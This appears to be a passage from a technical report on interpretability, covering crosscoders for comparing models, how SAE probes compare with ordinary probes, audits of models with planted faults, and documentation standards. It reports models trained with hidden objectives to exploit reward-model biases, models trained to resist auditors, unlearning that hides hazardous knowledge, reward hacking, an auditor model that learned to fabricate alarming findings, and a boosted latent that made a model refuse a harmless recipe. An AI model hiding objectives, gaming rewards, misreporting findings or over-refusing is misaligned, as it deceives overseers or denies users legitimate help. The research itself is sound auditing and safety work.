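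Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and built auditing methods that detect the behaviour from the weights. This strongly supports neuron entries, because a description written before fine-tuning can help explain what fine-tuning did. But such narrow training can leave unusually clear traces, so the result may not hold as well for the broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

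Engineers can also decide what to retest, with little computation, by comparing a SwiGLU neuron's three vectors before and after fine-tuning. If the output vector has hardly changed, the neuron still adds the same thing to the residual stream. If the gate vector has moved, they should retest which inputs make the neuron fire. Its firing can change even if the gate vector hasn't, because earlier layers may now send it different inputs.

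### Why not train a new dictionary?

Engineers could instead train a new SAE on the fine-tuned model and compare the two lists of latents. The trouble is that the lists would differ even if the model had not changed. On a fixed model, a new random seed is enough to replace many latents, and new training text replaces more. These figures are for dictionaries of 12,288 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small:

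| Difference between the two dictionaries | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 55% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories | 15% |
| Text: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

Each figure comes from a single pair of dictionaries on a small, old model, so the ordering is more reliable than the percentages. Some of the differences between dictionaries are easy to explain, since one trained on children's stories is unlikely to include a latent for legal citations. Yet dictionaries trained on one collection still reconstructed activations from the others reasonably well, so much of the information was the same even though different latents carried it.

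A team that retrains its dictionary on new text may therefore have to rewrite most of its catalogue even though the network hasn't changed. It would do better to keep the old dictionary as long as it passes its tests. If the team changes the model, the text and the seed together, it can't tell which change caused a latent to disappear.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this problem by training one dictionary on two models at once. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024. Both models read the same text, and each latent has a single score but two directions, one for each model:

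rebuilt base activation = sum of (score × base direction) + base bias

rebuilt chat activation = sum of (score × chat direction) + chat bias

If a latent is useful in both models, both of its directions should be long. If it is useful only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers sort latents by comparing the two lengths:

D = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / (the larger of the two))

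A latent counts as "chat-only" if its D is above 0.9, "base-only" if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A list of the chat-only latents looks like the change log that engineers need.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual sparsity penalty can put false entries in that log. For each latent, the penalty is λ times the latent's score times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty causes two kinds of error.

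One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the latent's score is 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. Including the concept in the latent's base direction adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 to the squared error. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the log lists the concept as new although the base model already had it.

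The other is latent decoupling. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a penalty of λ each, so the total is the same. Training therefore does not favor the shared latent, and the log may show one feature disappearing and another appearing when nothing has changed.

Minder and colleagues propose a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiplier β that best fits its scores and chat direction to each model's activations:

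β minimises the sum of ‖β × score × chat direction − activation‖²

ratio = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To tell the two errors apart, the team repeats the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on what the reconstruction misses.

They applied the test to crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the usual penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed. They fixed this by using BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores across a batch of texts. It has no penalty on the length of a direction, so training no longer favors shrinking one. Because the number of scores is fixed, a second latent for the same concept takes a place that another latent could use. Most of the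 chat-only latents in this version passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several reasons for refusing a request.

Minder and colleagues then added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. From the repaired crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest D. Near the start of a response, adding the top half of these closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, latents with a higher D did not have a larger effect.

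The repaired log is still incomplete. Adding every latent closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, and the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different circumstances. Engineers need that distinction to decide whether to write a new entry or amend an old one.

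### Models with different architectures

All of these results concern fine-tuning. For a newly trained model, the main evidence comes from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the first paper to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The models in each pair split text into tokens differently, so it first matched corresponding stretches of text.

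Their crosscoder has a set of latents for each model alone and a third set that both share. The team used this design to find a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and a GPT-OSS latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning up the copyright latent, which the team had not expected to find, made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

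The shared latents matter more for keeping old entries, because each one has a direction in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' directions in Qwen. The resulting vector made Qwen flatter users in a very similar way. The same method could in principle transfer an entry to a new model, but a few successful vectors don't show how many entries would survive.

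The lists of exclusive latents need more caution. Engineers choose the length of each list before training, so it does not measure how different the models are. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, the new design found more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives. The Communist Party latent appeared with all three random seeds, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared with only two. A latent is also called exclusive if the other model has no matching direction, even though that model may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for initial screening, followed by further tests. They also found that it can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, so it doesn't replace the crosscoder of Minder and colleagues.

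### A change record

Suppose a sports broadcaster fine-tunes Gemma 2 9B into a chat assistant and wants to keep the entry for latent 10455, the American football latent. Its engineers keep the old SAE and rerun the entry's tests. With invented figures, the change record might be:

| Test | Before | After | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the whole dictionary leaves unexplained | 20% | 22% | At most 25% | Pass |
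| Strength of the latent, relative to the old model | 1.0 | 0.8 | At least 0.5 | Pass |
| Scoring plays on which it scores above 5 | 93% | 78% | At least 90% | Fail |
| Tokens scoring above 5 that name a scoring play | 92% | 93% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Football answers that lose "touchdown" when it is off | 84% | 83% | At least 80% | Pass |
| Football answers that change in ways the entry doesn't mention | 2% | 9% | At most 5% | Fail |

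The strength test is latent scaling with the old model's scores and direction. Minder and colleagues leave open whether latent scaling works for dictionaries other than crosscoders, so the engineers would first need to check it on latents for which they already know the effect of the model change.

The failure on scoring plays is easy to repair. The latent is now 0.8 times as strong, so the engineers lower the threshold from 5 to 4 and repeat both firing tests on fresh text. To investigate the unexpected changes, the engineers read the altered answers and find that the assistant now offers video highlights when the latent is active. They add this to the effect field, with its own test and pass mark.

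The record also needs a rule for retiring the entry. The engineers could retire it if the latent's relative strength falls below 0.2, or if no threshold passes both firing tests on two fresh samples. They would keep the old record and never give its number to another latent. If the latent still fires but has lost its effect, they should mark the entry "dormant" instead, because a hazard can remain after the behaviour disappears. Shone and Dunlap tested methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If the engineers retired entries as soon as the behaviour disappeared, they could retire the entry for a hazard that is still there.

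Rerunning the firing tests alone, with 400 examples per entry, would take about 6.6 million judgments per layer for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Engineers could instead measure the strength of every latent and run the full tests only on those whose strength has changed. But measuring strength alone would miss a direction that has kept its firing pattern and gained a new function, as the backtracking direction may have done. Entries that matter for a known hazard therefore need their effect tests rerun after every update. Entries also need new firing tests when users start sending a different kind of text, even if the weights have not changed.

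This record could not be reused for a newly trained model, because the old SAE would not work on the new activations. Engineers could use a crosscoder to propose a counterpart for each old latent, but they should treat the proposals as drafts and rerun every test. Requirements for named concepts carry over more easily. "If the network predicts 'truck', wheels must be stronger than ears" doesn't refer to any particular unit, so it applies unchanged to the next image classifier. To check it, engineers must first learn a new map from that classifier's activations to the concepts.

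## Whether reviewing features finds faults

Retesting catalogue entries after every update takes a lot of work, so it is worth doing only if reviewers who use the catalogue find faults they would otherwise miss. A fair test therefore has to compare the catalogue with the best alternative. For a fault people can already describe, the best alternative is usually a probe trained on examples of that fault.

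### Latents against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They ran the text for each task through Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on the activation at the last token. The ordinary probes used the activation itself, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average scores differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

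The team expected latents to help when training examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns. To test this, they measured how much adding SAE probes to the options would help an engineer who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation examples, and uses it on new ones.

Adding SAE probes did not improve the engineer's results on average. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding them made no meaningful difference with as few as two training examples, or when only 5% of the examples were "yes". On wrongly labelled data, one SAE probe did worse in a direct comparison with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

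An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its baseline was too weak. Its SAE probe took each latent's highest score anywhere in the text, so it could pick up a concept mentioned early on. The baseline did the same with each separate number in the activation, which works poorly because those numbers seldom mean much on their own. The team built a stronger baseline that learns where in the text to look:

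probe's score = sum over tokens of (weight of the token × v·x)

weights = softmax of q·x over all tokens

Here x is the activation at a token. Training chooses q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which reads the concept. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The choice of baseline made a large difference:

| What the SAE probe could read | What it had to beat | Datasets on which it won |
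|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last-token probes | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last-token probes | 19.6% |
| Either | Last-token or whole-text probes | 8.7% |

Anyone who saw only the middle row would think SAEs did fairly well.

Individual results show how an entry can mislead a reviewer. One latent that responds to mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. Another latent detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a reviewer who searched the labels for Italy would not have found it.

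### Detecting harmful requests

Few of those tasks concern safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether detectors could tell when a user was asking for help with something harmful, which matters a great deal to safety reviewers. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others innocent by changing what the user wanted, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them mainly on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent versions that the detectors had not seen.

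An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents fit them and did well on fresh prompts of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, since a few meaningful latents ought to generalise better than a probe that can use anything. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

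A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation could use every latent at once, but it still did significantly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent, so choosing better latents would not have solved the problem.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, as the team acknowledges. The team had used latents to find differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the main test. Otherwise the ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

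### Whether probes are the right comparison

The Anthropic researcher Marks objected that these experiments don't test how well SAEs represent concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might not yield probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Another commenter in the same discussion gave one reason, which is that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the dataset builders' concept. A latent could track the model's concept exactly and still perform worse than a probe trained on the dataset. The commenter suggested testing how well latents predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

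This is a good point about documentation, because an entry should describe the network's concept, not the dataset's. It helps less when a reviewer has to detect harmful requests as a company's policy defines them. Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

### Audits of models with planted faults

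Probes need a known target, but investigators in a blind audit know only that something may be wrong. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting reward models' biases, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed.

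The audit showed that experts with full access can uncover a hidden objective, but it did not show that they needed latents to do it. Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of by exact words, was a good alternative to SAEs in this audit. The training data contained documents about the biases, so investigators could find the explanation by searching the data.

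Anthropic's later auditing game used a similar model but withheld the training data, so auditors could not look for the fault there. AI auditors that had SAEs but no natural language autoencoder almost never won. A catalogue of features ought to help most when the training data is unavailable, but here it helped very little, though human experts might have done better.

Anthropic has also used internal evidence when reviewing its own models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it used the vector for test awareness, which needed no catalogue. In the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to diagnose problems, and labelled latents helped confirm one finding, the rigged-calculator case. These reviews found real faults, but they were not blind and had no comparison group, so they can't show how many faults a review without internal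 evidence would have found.

Audits that rely on conversation alone are also improving. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question models whose standing instructions contained a hidden behaviour. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. But they also cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use mostly failed against models trained to resist them. Internal evidence could add the most in audits of such models.

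In their early attempts, they rewarded the auditor for finding alarming behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models with nothing to find in its training. People testing a catalogue face a similar risk, because a reviewer with tens of thousands of labels to search can easily find a few that sound sinister. A trial of a catalogue should therefore include models without faults as well as faulty ones. It should also give some reviewers a copy with the labels shuffled, to check that any benefit comes from the content of the entries.

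### Known faults, unknown faults and missing examples

These results fit Nanda's view that SAEs are better for discovery than for detecting a known concept. On this view, dictionaries should help reviewers more with unknown faults than with known ones.

The claim about known faults is well supported. Even companies that publish catalogues use probes to detect them. Goodfire, for example, has an online atlas of neurons, but its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that can check in real time for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

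The claim about unknown faults has weaker support. Kantamneni and colleagues found two faulty datasets with the help of latents. One was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels and was often correct. Three language models then voted on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. The other dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. The latent that best separated the two fired mainly on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could score well by checking the last character.

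In both cases, the team later found the same fault with an ordinary probe. In the second, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. The grammar latent was still considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled CoLA sentences, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels. An SAE also splits a classifier's evidence into parts that people can inspect separately, and Neuronpedia already has labels for many of them. These advantages are good reasons to look at latents early in an investigation, but they don't show that latents reveal faults that other methods can't.

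Marks thinks that the division into known and unknown faults misses the most important cases. Marks estimates that unknown faults account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that most of the rest comes from faults that people can name but can't isolate with examples. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model gives the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts the reviewer believes. If the reviewer labels the examples, both kinds of model will appear to be right every time, so a probe trained on those labels can't tell them apart, but an entry describing what each internal unit does might make it possible.

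Evidence for this third use is thin but promising. Marks and colleagues had earlier studied a classifier that guessed people's jobs from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They read descriptions of latents and removed the latents related to gender, which corrected the classifier without any examples that separated gender from job. Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. One participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability.

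The neuron detectors that Shone and Dunlap built suit this case better, because a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from existing records, without labelled examples. A catalogue could therefore provide a first detector as soon as somebody names a new hazard. Trained classifiers usually do better once labelled examples exist. Those may be available soon, because a language model can quickly write them for most kinds of harmful text, though not so easily for a model's hidden motives.

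Their work on unlearning may be the best example of a review that corrected the result of a behavioural test. The reviewers knew in advance that the hazard was cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored lower on questions about it after the training, so a reviewer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the training had worked. Examining the neurons helped to show how most of the methods hid the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases with a mechanism that resembled a backdoor.

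### What formal review asks for

Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, which lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare, does not require a catalogue of labels, firing conditions or effects for individual internal units. The list includes the system's general logic, main design choices, architecture, training data and test results. The item closest to internal features is "the relevance of the different parameters". As noted earlier, the records that Europe's aviation reports call for don't describe a network's internals either.

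Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that private reviewers such as auditors, insurers and large customers need evidence about the internal causes of a model's behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. They propose that models keep permanent logs linking each decision to the circuits behind it. An auditor could then check, for example, whether a circuit that detects bias works equally well for different groups of people. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of a model's internals gives false confidence. They concede that current methods don't scale to the largest models, so a law requiring such logs today would probably produce many accounts of this kind.

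*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets out eight requirements spanning an audit from start to finish. Experts in the relevant field, such as medicine, first define the safety property. Technical auditors find the circuits responsible for it and validate them. They then translate the explanation into terms the experts can use and estimate how much it covers. If developers make a correction, the auditors check that it lasts and look for side effects.

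According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't automatically find the relevant circuits in large models or translate circuits faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. A catalogue with good labels would help with translation, but whoever writes it would still have to work out what it leaves out.

### Making claims about features auditable

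An auditor also needs a standard form for the evidence. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim. The record has six fields: an identifier for the property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. Zhao's own example concerns an image classifier's resistance to attack. The same format could hold a claim about the latent that affects hexadecimal colour codes, here with invented figures:

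| Field | Image classifier | Hex-code latent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to a type of attack | Effect on hex-code answers |
| Description | What the claim means, in words | Suppressing the latent changes the colour code |
| Metric | Accuracy under a standard set of attacks | Share of 200 answers that change |
| Value | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Evidence | Hash of the model and a test log | Hashes of the model and the SAE, and a test log |
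| Context | Architecture, dataset and software version | Prompts, strength of suppression and sampling settings |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anything in the file does. A fine-tuned model would therefore no longer match the hash in its old records, and software could block the model's release until somebody had rerun the tests. A record for a latent also needs a hash of the SAE, because the model's hash doesn't identify which SAE the latent came from.

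Zhao suggests that such a record could also certify "the absence of deceptive circuits". This would be much harder to show than that a known latent has a stated effect, because deceptive circuits could be in parts of the network that no entry describes. If the record gave a precise value for their absence, readers could mistake a guess for a measurement.

Even careful studies of a network's internals can disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. Both studied networks trained on a task from algebra, such as working out the result of shuffling a list twice. One paper concluded that the networks represented each shuffle as a matrix and multiplied the matrices, while the other concluded that they sorted the shuffles into groups called cosets. A third paper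 later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare directly. The two papers disagreed even though the networks were tiny and the researchers knew exactly what task the networks performed, neither of which is true of a commercial language model.

Lan and colleagues explain how choices of method can produce such conflicts. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on an altered prompt, restores one component's activation from the original prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns:

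effect of a component = result with its activation restored − result without

Measuring the result as a probability instead of the model's raw score, or choosing a different altered prompt, can change which components appear most important. A large effect doesn't prove that a component is necessary, so an auditor should remove each component from the proposed circuit in turn and check whether the explanation gets worse.

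For sparse features, some researchers recommend checking how many of the relevant cases a latent detects, then intervening to find out whether another latent has absorbed the ones it misses. They also recommend tests on random networks and on inputs that the experimenters did not choose. Specialists know these checks, but there is no standard way to record whether a study has passed them. In biology, gene-expression experiments have had a reporting standard since 2001, which lists the minimum details that others need to interpret and repeat the work.

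Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on the guidelines before they have been tried in practice.

The most useful part of the proposal for a catalogue is its system for linking each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. When Brzozowski and Chung showed that a shared starting point explained the agreement between archetypal dictionaries, such a system could have flagged every entry that relied on that agreement.
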